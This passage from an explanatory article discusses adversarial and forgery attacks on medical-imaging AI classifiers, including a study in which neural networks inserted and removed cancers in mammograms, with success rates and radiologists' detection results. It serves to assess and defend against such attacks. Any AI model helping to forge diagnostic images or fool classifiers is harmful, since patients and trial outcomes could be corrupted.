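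The suggested motives for such attacks are mostly financial. Hirano and colleagues mention insurance fraud and the manipulation of drug and device approvals. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes a scenario from the radiologist Renato Cuocolo, in which an attacker secretly corrupts a small part of a hospital's data and demands payment to reveal which part. None of these motives depends on a condition being rare. One possible exception is a drug trial for a rare cancer, where changing a few patients' results could affect the outcome.

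Doctors might notice an adversarial attack because the perturbation leaves the visible signs of disease unchanged. Writing about their mammogram experiment in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue that an expert would see that the classifier's answer didn't match the picture. This protection is probably weaker for rare conditions, which doctors seldom see. It disappears if nobody examines the images the classifier marked as normal.

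Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a more deceptive attack, which used one neural network to remove cancers from mammograms and another to insert them into healthy ones. The resulting images are forgeries more than adversarial perturbations, since the attack changes the evidence on which a correct diagnosis depends. They misled the classifier on 42 of the 44 cancers it had recognised, but on only 209 of 319 healthy images. Cancers made up 17% of the test images, so the attack succeeded at a higher rate on the rarer class. But the classifier had recognised only 59% of cancers before the attack. When the reach of the attack is set to match the results on healthy images, the bell-curve calculation predicts that 87% of the recognised cancers would be misclassified, which is within the 95% interval of 85% to 99% for the measured rate. The classifier's low accuracy on unaltered images of cancer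 is therefore enough to explain the difference.

Five breast radiologists looked for forgeries among 436 mammograms, half of which had been altered. Each identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images and between 61% and 100% of the real ones. After studying 100 pairs of real and altered images, two found clearly more forgeries in a new set, but the least experienced found fewer. Radiologists in a clinic would have less reason to suspect forgery. In another experiment, described in The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, only 41% of 17 radiologists noticed without being told that some X-rays were artificial. Once told, they distinguished real from artificial images with 75% accuracy.
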